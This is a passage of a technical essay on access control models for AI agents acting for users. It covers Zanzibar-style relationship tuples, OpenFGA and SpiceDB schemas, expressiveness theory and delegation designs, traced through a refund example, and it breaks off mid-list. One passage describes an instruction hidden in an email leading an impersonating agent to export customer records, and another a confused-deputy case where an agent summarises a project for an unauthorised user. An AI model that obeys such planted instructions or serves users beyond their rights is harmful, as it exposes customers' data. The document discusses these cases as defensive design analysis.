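A social network may let Alice share a photo album with friends of her friends. The viewer's roles and attributes can't determine who gets access, because the same person can be a friend of a friend to Alice and a stranger to Bob. Fong (2011), in *Relationship-Based Access Control*, therefore bases each decision on how the resource's owner and the person asking are related. Fong sees parameterised roles such as manager(john) as encoding a relation between two people, and prefers to store the relation directly.

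Relations can also form chains. In Fong's policy language, the formula ⟨friend⟩⟨friend⟩a is true if two friend links lead from the owner to the person asking, a. Evaluating it requires searching the network to a depth of at most the number of nested links in the formula. Fong applied the model to health records, where a patient's general practitioner can read the record and can extend access to a cardiologist by making a referral.

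A chain like this delegates trust. If Alice shares an album with friends of friends, her friends partly decide who sees it. In the refund example, anyone who can add people to the north team decides who may refund orders for the accounts that team manages.

In Fong's model, relationships connect only people. *Relationship-Based Access Control* (2012), a later paper with the same short title as Fong's, also included relationships among resources, systems and contexts. Sellwood's doctoral thesis (2017) presented a relationship-based model for general computing.

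### Tuples and subject sets

Zanzibar stores each relationship as a tuple of the form `object#relation@user`. The tuple `team:north#member@user:alice` means Alice is a member of the north team. The part after the @ sign can also be a subject set (a "userset" in Zanzibar), which contains everyone who has a given relation to a given object. For instance, `account:12#manager@team:north#member` makes every member of the north team a manager of account 12.

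A team's members can include the members of another team, so nested groups need no separate mechanism. Some relations, such as the link from an order to its account, connect two objects and affect access only if a rule in the schema uses them.

Zanzibar identifies each user by an integer. OpenFGA, an open-source system, gives each subject a type and a name, as in `user:alice`, so a company can give agents their own type. Granting public access to `user:*` covers every present and future subject of type *user*. That includes the support agent if the company registered it as a *user*, but not if the company registered it as an *agent*.

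### Rewrite rules

Zanzibar lets each application define one rewrite rule for each relation on an object type, and the rule applies to all objects of that type. For example, a rule can let everyone who may edit a document also view it. Without the rule, the application would have to store a second tuple for every editor of every document, which would waste space and make the policy hard to change. A rule combines up to three kinds of leaf, shown below in the notation from OpenFGA's *Configuration Language*.

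| Leaf | Zanzibar's name | OpenFGA example | Subjects it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct tuples | `_this` | `[user, team#member]` | Those in stored tuples for this relation, including members of subject sets |
| Another relation on the same object | `computed_userset` | `editor` | Everyone who is an editor of this object |
| A relation reached through a linked object | `tuple_to_userset` | `viewer from parent` | Everyone who is a viewer of this object's parent |

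A rule combines its leaves with union, intersection and exclusion, which OpenFGA writes as `or`, `and` and `but not`. For example, `viewer: [user] or editor or viewer from parent` uses all three kinds of leaf. It lets a person view a document if they have a direct grant, can edit the document, or can view its folder.

### The recursive check

Pang and colleagues define the check as a recursive formula. For a user U, an object o and a relation r without a rewrite rule:

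```
CHECK(U, o#r) =
     a tuple o#r@U exists
  OR a tuple o#r@S exists, where S is a subject set
     and CHECK(U, S) is true
```

The first line checks for a direct grant. If there is none, the remaining lines find a group that has the relation and check whether U is in that group, which may require checking further groups.

Rewrite rules add cases to the same procedure. When a rule refers to another relation r′ on the same object, the service evaluates CHECK(U, o#r′). When a rule refers to a relation r′ reached through a link, the service evaluates CHECK(U, o′#r′) for each linked object o′, and one success is enough. A union succeeds if any part is true, an intersection if every part is true, and an exclusion if the first part is true and the second is false.

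In *Overlaying Governance*, a paper on agent authorization, Ibrahim and Li (2026) express the same rule with sets. A check succeeds exactly when the subject belongs to the set of subjects that the schema and tuples define for that object and relation. They also assume that the graph has no cycles. Without that assumption, a naive evaluator could loop forever if two teams each contained the other's members.

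### Tracing Alice's refund

The schema below, in OpenFGA's language, covers condition 2, whether Alice may refund this order. It also lets the company block individual people from an order, for example because they placed it themselves.

```
model
  schema 1.1

type user

type team
  relations
    define member: [user, team#member]

type account
  relations
    define manager: [user, team#member]

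type order
  relations
    define account: [account]
    define blocked: [user]
    define can_refund: manager from account but not blocked
```

The company has stored five tuples:

```
1  order:447#account@account:12
2  account:12#manager@team:north#member
3  team:north#member@user:alice
4  team:north#member@user:carol
5  order:447#blocked@user:carol
```

When Alice asks for the refund, the enforcement point sends the check CHECK(user:alice, order:447#can_refund). The service evaluates it as follows:

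1. The rule for `can_refund` has two parts. Alice must be a manager of the order's account, and she must not be blocked from the order.
2. Tuple 1 links order 447 to account 12, so the first part becomes CHECK(user:alice, account:12#manager).
3. No tuple names Alice as a manager of account 12. Tuple 2 names the members of the north team, so the service evaluates CHECK(user:alice, team:north#member).
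4. Tuple 3 names Alice directly. This check is true, and therefore so is the first part of the rule.
5. For the second part, the service looks for Alice among the people blocked from order 447. It finds only Carol, so this part is false.
6. Alice is a manager and is not blocked. The answer is *allowed*.

Suppose Alice leaves the team and an administrator deletes tuple 3. Steps 1 to 3 proceed as before. At step 4, the service finds Carol in the north team but not Alice, and it finds no other team whose members belong to the north team. Alice therefore isn't a team member or a manager of account 12, and the answer is *denied*. Bob gets the same answer because no chain connects him to the account.

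If the company moves account 12 to the south team, it replaces tuple 2 with `account:12#manager@team:south#member`. This single replacement changes who may refund every order of the account. The attribute version required updating each order or doing a fresh calculation for each request.

Carol is in the north team, so only tuple 5 stops her from refunding the order. If nobody writes that tuple, or someone deletes it by mistake, she can issue the refund. Most missing tuples cause a wrongful denial, but a missing tuple on the excluded side of a rule can cause a wrongful grant, much as a missing attribute can disable a forbid rule in Cedar.

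OpenFGA's *Concepts* explains that the system rejects a tuple if the schema doesn't allow its subject's type, so nobody can record Alice as the account of order 447. However, it would accept `team:north#member@user:bob` even if Bob weren't in the team, because the types are right. The company therefore has to control who writes tuples, including through the agent's tools, as carefully as it controls who edits attributes.

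### Reading, changing and listing permissions

Zanzibar has four other main operations:

- **Read** returns stored tuples and ignores rewrite rules. Reading the `can_refund` relation of order 447 would return nothing, even though Alice may refund the order, because the schema derives that relation.
- **Write** adds or deletes tuples. Two administrators who reassign account 12 at the same moment could leave it with two managing teams. To prevent this, an application can read the account's tuples together with a special lock tuple, and make its changes conditional on nobody having altered the lock since.
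- **Watch** returns changes to tuples in time order, so that an application can keep its own index up to date.
- **Expand** returns the subjects that have a relation to an object, as a tree of users, subject sets and set operators.

A check doesn't return a reason, so OpenFGA recommends using Expand to find out why a user has access. In OpenFGA, an administrator has to call Expand again on each subject set in the result to see the whole chain. For order 447, these calls would lead from the refund rule to the managers of account 12, and then to the members of the north team.

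Agents and auditors often need a list of every resource a subject may access, or every subject that may access a resource. A request for such a list is called a reverse query. Pang and colleagues describe how applications used Expand to build search indexes, but they describe no operation that directly lists a user's objects. OpenFGA's *What is Google Zanzibar?* presents its two reverse queries, ListObjects and ListUsers, as additions to the published design. With the five tuples above, ListUsers would return only Alice for refunds on order 447.

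For the audit of 500 users and 10,000 orders, 500 ListObjects requests could therefore replace the 5 million simulated ones. But the lists can be incomplete, because by default ListObjects stops after three seconds or 1,000 results and returns what it has found. If Alice is allowed to refund 4,000 orders, at least 3,000 of them will be missing. This is inconvenient for an agent choosing an order, but more serious for an auditor, because an order's absence from the list doesn't prove that Alice lacks access to it.

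### Contextual tuples

Some relationships are stored in another system, and copying them all into the graph means keeping both copies in sync. OpenFGA's *Contextual Tuples* describes how the caller can instead send extra tuples with a request, which the service treats as stored for that request only. For example, a company could leave out tuple 3 and have the enforcement point take Alice's team from her login token and send `team:north#member@user:alice` with the check. The rest of the trace would be the same.

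Contextual tuples can also select one of several relationships. If Alice works for two client organisations but has logged in to only one, the enforcement point can send the tuple for that organisation, and a suitably written schema will exclude her access through the other.

OpenFGA accepts up to 100 contextual tuples per request and validates them against the schema. A contextual tuple takes precedence over a stored tuple with the same user, relation and object. A company could in principle send every relationship this way, but it would then have to look them all up before each check, which storing the graph was meant to avoid. Tuples taken from a login token can also go out of date, like any attribute pushed with a request.

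The validation checks that contextual tuples have valid types but not that they are true, so the enforcement point should build them from a verified token, not from arguments that the language model wrote.

### OpenFGA and SpiceDB

SpiceDB also follows Zanzibar's design, but its schema language separates stored facts from computed ones. A *relation* can hold tuples, while a *permission* is always the result of a rule. The order type from the refund schema would look like this in SpiceDB:

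```
definition order {
  relation account: account
  relation blocked: user
  permission refund = account->manager - blocked
}
```

The arrow corresponds to `from`, and the minus sign to `but not`. This division prevents anyone from bypassing the rule by writing a tuple that gives Bob the refund permission directly.

OpenFGA uses `define` for both direct and derived grants, and one relation can combine them, as `viewer: [user] or editor` does. A developer can prevent direct grants, as SpiceDB does for permissions, by leaving out the types in square brackets. The refund schema does this for `can_refund`. If someone later adds `[user] or` to that line, direct grants become possible and would bypass the account. The two languages can express the same refund policy, but in OpenFGA a reviewer has to look for the brackets to see which relations accept tuples.

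OpenFGA and SpiceDB also handle facts supplied at request time differently. In OpenFGA, the enforcement point can send Alice's team as a contextual tuple. In SpiceDB, a caller usually passes such facts as values for a caveat, SpiceDB's name for a condition on a tuple.

### Where the graph falls short for agents

A plain tuple contains no amount or time, so the graph cannot decide condition 4, the refund limit, or condition 5, the expiry of the grant. The company could define a separate relation for small refunds, but the limit would then be in code outside the policy, as with the small-refund tool under RBAC. Condition 6 depends on earlier calls. Sellwood's model supports policies based on history, but Zanzibar's Check doesn't keep a running total.

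*Policy as Code, Policy as Type* (2025) illustrates the difficulty using a film site that restricts some titles to viewers over 13. Zanzibar can represent this with one set of all viewers and another of those over 13, each linked to the film ratings its members may watch. The paper calls the result "a bit tortured" and warns that continually changing rights could cause significant churn. The graph needs a new tuple when a viewer turns 13, while a rule that compares the viewer's birth date with today's date needs no update. Ibrahim and Li chose OpenFGA for their agent framework because it can attach conditions to tuples, which Zanzibar as published cannot do.

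Another limit is that each check has only one subject. The refund depends on two, because the support agent must be allowed to use the tool and Alice must be allowed to refund the order. An `and` in the schema doesn't combine them, because a rule such as `manager from account and approved_agent` requires the *same* subject to be both a manager and an approved agent. The rule would deny both Alice, who isn't an agent, and the agent, which isn't a manager. With this schema, the enforcement point has to make two checks and require both to succeed. Checking only the agent would bring back the confused deputy problem.

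Tallam argues that Zanzibar and its descendants were designed for people using static resources, and that they do not natively handle delegation between agents or results drawn from several sources. The delegation claim is disputable, since a tuple can name an agent as its subject, and Ibrahim and Li represent delegation chains as relationships. Combined results are a harder problem, because checks on each source don't cover what an agent produces by joining them. For example, an agent may pass one check to read a list of salaries by job title and another to read a staff directory, then join the two to reveal what each person earns.

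Checks can also require many lookups when groups are deeply nested or have many subgroups. Suppose a group contains 20 subgroups, and each of those contains 20 more. The service can allow Alice as soon as it finds that she belongs to one of them, but it may have to search all 421 groups, including the top one, before it can deny her. Fong's formulas limit the depth of the search in advance, whereas in Zanzibar the search gets deeper whenever someone nests another group.

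Google's remedy is an index named Leopard. For each group, it lists all the groups beneath it at any depth, and for each user, the groups they belong to directly. A user is a member if the two lists have an entry in common:

```
MEMBER2GROUP(user) ∩ GROUP2GROUP(group) ≠ ∅
```

This replaces the long search with one comparison, but updates take more work. According to Pang and colleagues, adding or deleting a single tuple can cause tens of thousands of changes to the index.

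Updates matter more with agents because permissions may last only as long as a task. If the company records each of Alice's delegations as a plain tuple, it has to write the tuple when the task begins and delete it when the task ends. If 500 users each start 40 tasks a day, that makes 20,000 writes and 20,000 deletions. Zanzibar had a very different load at Google, where reads outnumbered writes by two orders of magnitude and writes were the slowest operation.

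A company of this size could probably handle 40,000 changes a day. The deletions are the greater worry, because if the runtime crashes after the refund but before the deletion, the tuple stays in the graph and every later check will treat Alice's delegation as still in force.

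## Can each model express the policies of the others?

Whether one model can express another's policies depends on whether the translation must give the same answers only for one fixed state of the records or also after every later change. For example, two access control systems may agree on every refund today but disagree tomorrow, after Alice has changed teams.

### Matching one state, or every change

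Any of the three models can reproduce a fixed set of permissions. Suppose the company freezes its records and lists every combination of subject, action and resource that it currently allows. It can store this list as permissions in one role per subject, as an attribute on each resource that names the permitted subjects, or as one relationship tuple per combination. By this standard the models are equally expressive for any finite set of users and orders. But the list doesn't record why Alice may refund order 447. When she leaves the north team, an administrator of the original system deletes one membership, whereas an administrator of the copy has to find every entry that depended on it.

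Tripunitara and Li proposed a stricter test in *Comparing the Expressive Power of Access Control Models* (2004) and set it out in full in *A Theory for Comparing the Expressive Power of Access Control Models* (2007). They describe an access control scheme by its possible states, the questions one can ask about a state, the answers, and the rules for moving between states. The rules matter because two schemes can store the same kind of data and still behave differently. For example, two schemes from the 1970s both keep a table of each subject's rights over each object. One has a few fixed ways of transferring rights, and an algorithm can efficiently determine whether a user could ever obtain a particular right. The other permits arbitrary commands for changing the table, and no algorithm can determine this in every case.

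A translation in this theory maps scheme A's starting state, rules of change and questions to counterparts in scheme B. It is a *state-matching reduction* if two conditions hold:

1. For every state that A can reach, B can reach a state that gives the same answers to all the translated questions.
2. For every state that B can reach, A can reach a state that gives the same answers.

Tripunitara and Li also define a weaker test, called simply a *reduction*, in which the matching state may differ from question to question.

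Their example of file ownership shows why the difference matters. In one scheme, each file has exactly one owner, and a single command transfers it from Alice to Bob. The translation into RBAC gives each file an owner role, which administrators manage under a set of rules called ARBAC97. No single ARBAC97 operation can both add and remove something, so the transfer takes two steps, and between them the file has two owners or none. Each separate question, such as whether Bob could ever own the file, still has the same answer in the translation, so the translation is a reduction. But Alice and Bob could both own the file at once in the translation, which is impossible in the original. Tripunitara and Li prove that no state-matching reduction exists here. A company that moves account 12 between teams by changing two role assignments has the same problem, because for a moment both teams or neither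 can issue refunds.

Some earlier comparisons used a much more permissive notion, asking only whether a program could use an implementation of scheme B to provide the functions of scheme A. Tripunitara and Li show how little this requires by imitating RBAC on top of a scheme in which only an object's owner may grant rights to it. After each role assignment, their program copies entries in the table of rights until nothing more changes. Other researchers had already used roles to imitate a table-based scheme so flexible that no algorithm can decide its safety. Together, the two constructions would make one of the simplest schemes as expressive as one of the most complex. Tripunitara and Li conclude that almost all access control schemes are equivalent by this notion.

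The ownership result applies to RBAC with ARBAC97, not to RBAC in general. Core RBAC defines what data administrators store but not how they may change it. A claim that RBAC is more or less expressive than another model therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the rules for changing that data.

### Roles as attributes

ABAC can represent a role as one value of an attribute that can hold several. Jin, Krishnan and Sandhu worked out this translation in full in *A Unified Attribute-Based Access Control Model Covering DAC, MAC and RBAC* (2012). They looked for an attribute model with just enough features to reproduce RBAC and two older models: DAC, which uses access lists that owners control, and MAC, which uses security labels.

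In their translation, a session *s* has an attribute srole(*s*), the set of its active roles. Each object *o* has one attribute per operation, which holds the roles that may perform that operation on it. For refunds, this attribute could be called refundrole(*o*), and the rule would be:

```
allow refund(s, o)  if  some r in srole(s) is also in refundrole(o)
```

If order 447 lists {refund clerk} and Alice's session has {refund clerk, order reader} active, the refund is allowed because the two sets share a role. With a role hierarchy, the rule instead requires an active role that is equal or senior to one on the order's list. A separate constraint lets a session activate only roles that its user holds.

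Jin and colleagues assume that every attribute has a finite range of values. They cover core and hierarchical RBAC but leave separation of duty, and the expressive power of their own model, to future work. Their construction reproduces RBAC's access decisions, but they do not prove that every change of state matches. In their model, for example, changing a user's attributes ends all of that user's sessions. If an administrator gave Alice an extra role during a conversation, her session would end, which core RBAC does not require.

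Translating attributes into roles is less efficient. Suppose a company has 8 regions, 5 customer tiers and 6 languages, and a clerk may handle an order only if all three match. One ABAC rule can check this with three comparisons. Core RBAC gives a user the combined permissions of all their active roles, so a clerk with separate roles for the north region and for French could handle any order that is northern or French. The company therefore needs a role for each combination, or 8 × 5 × 6 = 240 roles, and a ninth region would add 30 more.

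### Roles and attribute values as objects

In ReBAC, a role can be an object with members. Three tuples are enough for a small hierarchy:

```
role:refund_clerk#member@user:alice
role:refund_clerk#member@role:refund_supervisor#member
order:447#refunder@role:refund_clerk#member
```

The middle tuple makes every supervisor count as a clerk, so supervisors inherit the clerks' permissions. However, these tuples record which roles Alice holds but not which are active. To record that too, the company could make the session a subject and store `role:refund_clerk#member@session:9`.

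If Alice loses the clerk role while session 9 is open, core RBAC denies the next call because its procedure checks that the session's user still holds each active role. In the graph, the session's own tuple remains, so the check succeeds. The translation therefore stays correct only if the company deletes Alice's role tuple and the session's tuple together.

Tripunitara and Li use a state-matching reduction to show that a version of RT, a language for managing trust between organisations, can express an RBAC scheme in which administrators assign and remove users but don't change the roles themselves. RT statements resemble relationship tuples. A statement that makes someone a member of a role has the same form as a direct tuple, and one that makes all members of one role members of another has the same form as a tuple with a subject set. The proof relies on RT's own rules of change, so it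 doesn't carry over to Zanzibar automatically.

An attribute with a finite range can become a relationship by the same method. Each value becomes an object, and subjects and resources link to it:

```
region:north#staff@user:alice
order:447#region@region:north
```

With the rewrite rule `can_view: staff from region`, Alice may view the order because she and the order link to the same region. A path through a shared object replaces the attribute test `user.region == order.region`. Tuples can also express ordered values. For five clearance levels, four tuples such as `level:3#holder@level:4#holder` make holders of each level count as holders of all lower levels.

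### When are attributes and relationships equivalent?

*Classifying and Comparing Attribute-Based and Relationship-Based Access Control* (Ahmed, Sandhu and Park, 2017) compares versions of ABAC and ReBAC that have different features. It distinguishes entity attributes, whose values are entities in the system, such as an order's owner, from attributes whose values are not, such as a person's age. An entity attribute works like a link in a graph. A structured attribute groups several values, so it can also record facts about the link, such as who assigned a supervisor to a project.

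| Attributes in ABAC | Graph in ReBAC | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Non-entity only | Typed objects and links | Neither can express the other |
| Entity only | Typed objects and links | Equivalent |
| Entity and non-entity | Also attributes on objects | Equivalent |
| Structured entity | Also simple attributes on links | ABAC is more expressive |
| Structured entity and non-entity | Structured attributes on objects and links | Equivalent |

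Whether ABAC includes ReBAC therefore depends largely on which version of each model one means. The boundary between them also depends on the schema. As Ahmed and colleagues note, a role is an entity in a system that defines roles as entities and an ordinary value in one that doesn't. Turning "north" into an object, as above, changes it from a value to an entity and so moves it across this boundary.

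Whether one model can express another's policies also depends on what can change. Ahmed and colleagues match a graph whose links can change to attributes whose values can change, and a graph that can gain new objects to attributes whose set of possible values can grow. An ABAC system with a fixed, finite set of values can't express a graph to which a company keeps adding customers, because each new customer would have to become a possible value.

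The proofs are short sketches. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to use Tripunitara and Li's theory because it requires a complete specification of each model and would limit the results to those specifications. Their comparison also ignores policy languages and assumes that every non-entity attribute, including time, has a finite range. Because of these two simplifications, it leaves out one policy that a plain graph can't express and another that ordinary attribute rules can't express.

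### Why tuples cannot compare arbitrary amounts

A finite set of plain tuples cannot decide, for every amount *x* and limit *y* in whole cents, whether *x* is at most *y*. The tuples and the schema contain only finitely many numbers, so there are two that appear in neither, say 7,000,001 and 7,000,002. Exchanging these two numbers leaves the stored data unchanged. A check that only follows tuples must therefore give the same answer to "is 7,000,001 at most 7,000,002?" as to the reverse question, although the correct answer is yes to the first and no to the second.

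The argument doesn't rule out a single fixed limit. There are only 25,000 possible refund amounts from one cent to 250 dollars, so the company could store a tuple for each and deny all others. Raising the limit to 300 dollars would then take 5,000 new tuples. Alternatively, the enforcement point could compare the numbers itself and send a contextual tuple that marks the amount as within the limit, but the comparison would then happen outside the graph. The expiry of Alice's grant poses the same difficulty, because it requires comparing the current time with whatever expiry time the grant contains. OpenFGA and SpiceDB handle such comparisons by attaching conditions to tuples, which makes them hybrids.

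### Why attribute rules struggle with nested groups

A rule can follow relationships by chaining attributes, which means applying one attribute to the result of another. For example, manager(account(order 447)) gives the team that manages the order's account. Chaining works well when the rule's author knows how many links to follow. A rule that tests Alice's team, its parent group and that group's parent covers three levels, but it misses a fourth if the company adds one.

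To cover every depth, the rule needs the transitive closure of the direct links, which connects two groups whenever a chain of any length joins them. First-order rules, built from tests on direct links with "and", "or", "not", "there is" and "for all", can't define this closure. This follows from Gaifman's locality theorem: every first-order rule has a distance *d* such that the rule gives the same result for any two pairs of groups whose surroundings look the same up to *d* links away.

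In a chain of 100 teams, each directly inside the next, teams 30 and 70 both have at least ten teams on either side. Within ten links, the pair (30, 70) therefore looks the same as the pair (70, 30), so a rule with *d* = 10 must give both the same answer. That answer is wrong for one of them, because team 30 is inside team 70 but not the reverse. A rule with a larger *d* fails in the same way on a longer chain.

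Zanzibar's check is not subject to this limit because it calls itself for each group it finds. RBAC with a hierarchy avoids the limit too, since a senior role inherits from all the roles below it at any depth. Cedar also avoids it because its built-in membership test follows the links the application supplies. The limit therefore applies to attribute rules over direct links, not to every product called ABAC.

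A company can also work around this limit by storing every group above Alice as an attribute, such as `all_groups = {north, sales, europe}`. The rule then needs only one membership test, but updates take more work. If the company moves a sales division of 2,000 people from one region to another, it has to update 2,000 attributes, whereas with the graph it would change one link.

Deleting one friendship does not always end a friend-of-a-friend relationship. In an example from Ahmed and colleagues, John is a friend of two of Alice's friends, Amy and Carol. If John and Amy fall out, he is still connected to Alice through Carol, so his name should stay on Alice's list of friends of friends. Ahmed and colleagues therefore store the paths "Amy.John" and "Carol.John" instead of just the name.

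The number of paths can grow quickly with the depth of the group hierarchy. Suppose ten levels of groups lie between Alice and the whole company, with two groups at each level, and each group belongs to both groups above it. If Alice belongs to both groups at the bottom, 1,024 paths lead from her to the top through only 20 groups. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that storing paths gives constant-time checks and polynomial-time updates, while chaining gives polynomial-time checks and constant-time updates. Their estimate for updating stored paths is reasonable only if the policy limits the depth in advance. Recomputing Alice's groups from the direct links after each change avoids storing the paths.

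### Logics, paths and Datalog

Languages for relationship policies also differ in how they handle nested groups. Each formula in Fong's modal logic limits the search depth in advance. The logic also has difficulty counting people, because a formula requiring a colleague who is a doctor and a colleague who is a manager may be satisfied by one person who is both. Fong and co-authors later proposed hybrid logic, which can name a person found during the search and require the next one to be someone else. It can express policies such as "at least two colleagues" without the exponential growth in formula size that earlier modal languages needed. But in their standard forms, both logics translate into first-order logic, so neither can follow nested groups to an unlimited depth.

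*Path Conditions and Principal Matching* (Crampton and Sellwood, 2014) instead describes the route between two entities. Its path conditions resemble regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. A semicolon joins two steps, and a plus sign repeats a step one or more times. The condition `member+ ; manages ; owns` therefore leads from a user through any number of nested teams to an account and its orders. However, a single path can't require two colleagues to be different people.

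*A Datalog Framework for Modeling Relationship-based Access Control Policies* combines hybrid logic and path expressions in one framework, with extensions for prohibitions and time. Datalog is a rule language for databases in which a rule may refer to itself. Condition 2 of the refund example, whether Alice may refund this order, looks like this in Datalog, where `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

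```
can_refund(U, O) :- account(O, A), manager(A, U), not blocked(O, U).
manager(A, U)    :- managing_team(A, T), member(T, U).
member(T, U)     :- direct_member(T, U).
member(T, U)     :- subteam(T, S), member(S, U).
```

The last rule uses *member* to define *member*, and this recursion provides the transitive closure. The program closely follows the OpenFGA schema for the same condition. Datalog can also handle the cycles that Ibrahim and Li rule out by assumption, because two teams that contain each other get the same members. Exclusion is harder to handle, because a rule that makes someone a member if they are *not* a member has no consistent answer. Datalog systems therefore commonly forbid a relation from depending on its own negation.

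Prohibitions also add expressive power. A policy can express one as a negated condition, such as "not blocked", or as a separate deny rule, such as Cedar's *forbid*. *On the Expressive Power of Negated Conditions and Negative Authorizations* (Iyer, Masoumzadeh and Narendran, 2022) examines both forms. In Cedar, a deny rule overrides every permit rule, while a negated condition restricts only the rule that contains it. Core RBAC has neither form in its access decision, so to stop Carol from refunding order 447 while her teammates still can, an administrator must move her to a role without that permission.

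### Size, updates and review

Tripunitara and Li deliberately left efficiency out of their theory because they saw no principled way to penalise a design for slow updates without crediting it for fast checks. For example, adding someone to a role can grant any number of permissions in one step, while a plain table of rights needs a separate entry for each but answers a check with a single lookup. Two schemes can therefore count as equally expressive even when one takes far more computation to run.

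To compare the models on condition 2, suppose the company has 500 users in 20 teams of 25. Each team manages 10 accounts, and each account has 50 orders, which makes 10,000 orders. The table shows how many facts the company has to store, and how many changes it has to make when an account or a person moves to another team. Overwriting an attribute counts as one change, while replacing an assignment or a tuple counts as two.

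| Way of storing the policy | Stored facts | Changes when an account moves | Changes when a person moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every permitted user and order | 250,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| One role per account | 15,000 | 50 | 20 |
| Team roles senior to account roles | 10,700 | 2 | 2 |
| Managing team as an attribute of each order | 10,500 | 50 | 1 |
| Relationship tuples | 10,700 | 2 | 2 |

All five designs give the same answers once the changes are complete. The choice of design within a model can matter more than the choice of model. With a role hierarchy, moving an account takes 2 changes instead of 50, the same as with relationship tuples. The attribute design stores the fewest facts but needs 50 changes when an account moves, unless its rule follows the link from the order to its account.

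The counts also don't measure how easy it is to review who has access. Review is easiest when role assignments list everyone with access, and hardest when an auditor has to search the records for everyone who satisfies an attribute rule. Ahmed and colleagues accept that equivalence in theory is not enough to choose a model, and they call for studies of performance, maintainability, robustness and agility.

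The theory also doesn't account for the order of events. Tripunitara and Li give the example of an auditor who asks whether Alice received access to a sensitive file only after her husband Bob gained privileged access to the system. Two schemes can reach matching states through different sequences of changes, so even a state-matching reduction doesn't preserve the answer. Similarly, an investigator who wants to know whether Alice delegated a refund before or after the agent issued it needs a dated log as well as the current permissions.

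## How does each model represent an agent acting for a user?

Conditions 1 to 3 of the refund example are that the support agent may use the refund tool, that Alice may refund order 447, and that she has delegated the refund to the agent. In the four common designs, the agent can impersonate Alice, use its own permissions, need both its own permission and hers, or work under a grant for a single task. The table compares these designs for a company where Alice's team manages 500 of the 10,000 orders, assuming the agent's own permissions cover refunds on all 10,000.

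| Design | Conditions checked | What the agent can do while serving Alice | Names in the log | How to withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 2 | Refund 500 orders, and do anything else Alice may do | Alice | Cancel the credential that the agent borrowed |
| Own permissions | 1 | Refund all 10,000 orders | The agent | Remove the agent's permission, which stops it for every user |
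| Both permissions | 1 and 2, and 3 if the company records delegations | Refund 500 orders | Alice and the agent | Delete the delegation, or remove either party's permission |
| Task grant | 3, with separate checks for 1 and 2 | Refund order 447 | Alice, the agent and the task | Delete the grant for that task |

### Acting as Alice

With impersonation, the runtime presents Alice's own credential, so the decision service receives the same request as if she had issued the refund herself. In RBAC the session belongs to Alice, in ABAC the rule tests her attributes, and in ReBAC the check is CHECK(user:alice, order:447#can_refund).

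This design stops Bob because his requests run under his own credential, and he has no right to refund order 447. However, the company can't block the agent from the refund tool without also blocking Alice, because nothing in the request distinguishes the two. If Alice is also allowed to export customer records, an instruction hidden in an email could make the agent export them, and the log would attribute the export to her. Ibrahim and Li classify impersonation as full delegation, in which the agent acts for the user without constraints.

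OpenFGA's *AI Agent Authorization* distinguishes acting "on behalf of" a user from acting "as" that user. It recommends giving the agent its own identity, so that a company can revoke the agent's access without affecting the user's.

### Using the agent's own permissions

A company can also treat the agent like another member of staff. OpenFGA's *Modeling Agents as Principals* does this for an issue tracker by adding `agent` to relations that previously accepted only users. Both users and agents can then be members of a project or of a whole organisation. The rule for reading a project is:

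```
define can_read: can_edit or member or member from organization
```

Because of the last part of this rule, an agent that belongs to an organisation can read all of its projects.

Suppose Bob is a contractor who belongs to project beta but not to the organisation, Acme. A reporting agent belongs to Acme as a whole:

```
project:alpha#organization@organization:acme
project:beta#organization@organization:acme
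project:beta#member@user:bob
organization:acme#member@agent:reporting-bot
```

Bob has no role in project alpha or in Acme, so the service denies his request to read alpha. He then asks the reporting agent to summarise it. If the enforcement point checks only the agent, the service follows the link from alpha to Acme, finds the agent among Acme's members and returns *allowed*, so Bob receives a summary of a project he does not have permission to read.

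OpenFGA recommends making agents members of single projects rather than the whole organisation. That limits how much Bob can reach through the agent, but an agent that belongs only to alpha would still read alpha for him, so the enforcement point has to check Bob's access too. OpenFGA suggests sending the user and agent checks in one batch.

Adding agents to an existing relation also gives them every permission that relation grants. In the full schema, whoever reports an issue may delete it, and agents may report issues. An agent that files issues from customer emails could therefore delete those issues.

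ABAC has the same weakness if a rule tests only the agent's attributes, such as whether its department matches the resource's. In RBAC, the agent holds the role. An administrator can assign it, or Alice can delegate it under RBDM0. That model, from Barka and Sandhu's *A Role-Based Delegation Model and Some Extensions*, was designed for delegation between people.

RBDM0 divides the members of a role into original members, whom an administrator assigned, and delegated members. A relation called *can-delegate* lists pairs of roles. If it contains (account manager, support agent), Alice, an original account manager, can make the support agent a delegated member of her role. She can delegate only the whole role. The agent cannot pass it on and loses it after a period that Alice chooses.

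This satisfies condition 3 in a sense, because Alice made the grant herself. But the agent now holds the account manager role regardless of who is asking, so Bob could use the role through the agent. Core RBAC could confine the role to the session in which the agent serves Alice, but Barka and Sandhu leave sessions out of their model.

Revocation is also imprecise. Any original member of the role can remove a delegated member, so Carol, who manages the same account, could end Alice's delegation. The basic model stores only the agent, the role and a duration, not who made the delegation. If Alice and Carol both delegate the role to the agent, the agent has only one membership, and removing it ends both delegations. Barka and Sandhu consider letting only the delegating user revoke, but list multiple sponsors and cascading revocation among the complications.

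### Requiring both permissions

If a refund requires both the user and the agent to have permission, Bob's request is denied because he isn't allowed to refund the order, and Alice's request is denied if her agent doesn't have the refund tool. RBAC and ReBAC need two checks for this, since each check has one subject. ABAC needs only one, because a rule can test the user and the agent as separate attributes. The Cedar refund rule does this, with the agent as `principal` and Alice as `context.user`. OAuth's token exchange standard can supply both values in one token, with the user as the subject and the agent as the actor.

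The agent can now do no more than Alice, but it can refund 500 orders when she asked about only one. The two permissions also don't show that she asked for anything, so a faulty nightly job could name Alice as the user and pass both checks. To meet condition 3, the company has to record her delegation, for example with the tuple `user:alice#delegatee@agent:support`, which follows Ibrahim and Li's schema.

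Ibrahim and Li build delegation into a single check on the agent. Their schema starts with the people who may view a resource, follows their delegations to agents, and keeps only agents with an active session in the resource's scope, such as a department or project. In shortened form:

```
define chain_agents_for_view: can_execute_on_my_behalf from viewer
define delegated_agent_viewer: ags_in_scope and chain_agents_for_view
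```

They prove that an agent passes only if some user who may view the resource has delegated to it, directly or through other agents. That user need not be the one making the request. If a refund permission followed the same pattern, Bob could ask the support agent to refund order 447, and the check would succeed because of Alice's delegation. The session in their schema records which agent is acting but not for whom, so the enforcement point has to check Bob separately.

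### Granting one task

A task grant limits the agent to what a particular request needs. The closest role-based equivalent is PBDM, a delegation model that Zhang, Oh and Sandhu (2003), in *PBDM*, developed because RBDM0 can't delegate part of a role. Alice would use it in three steps:

1. She creates a temporary delegation role.
2. She gives that role one permission, to refund order 447.
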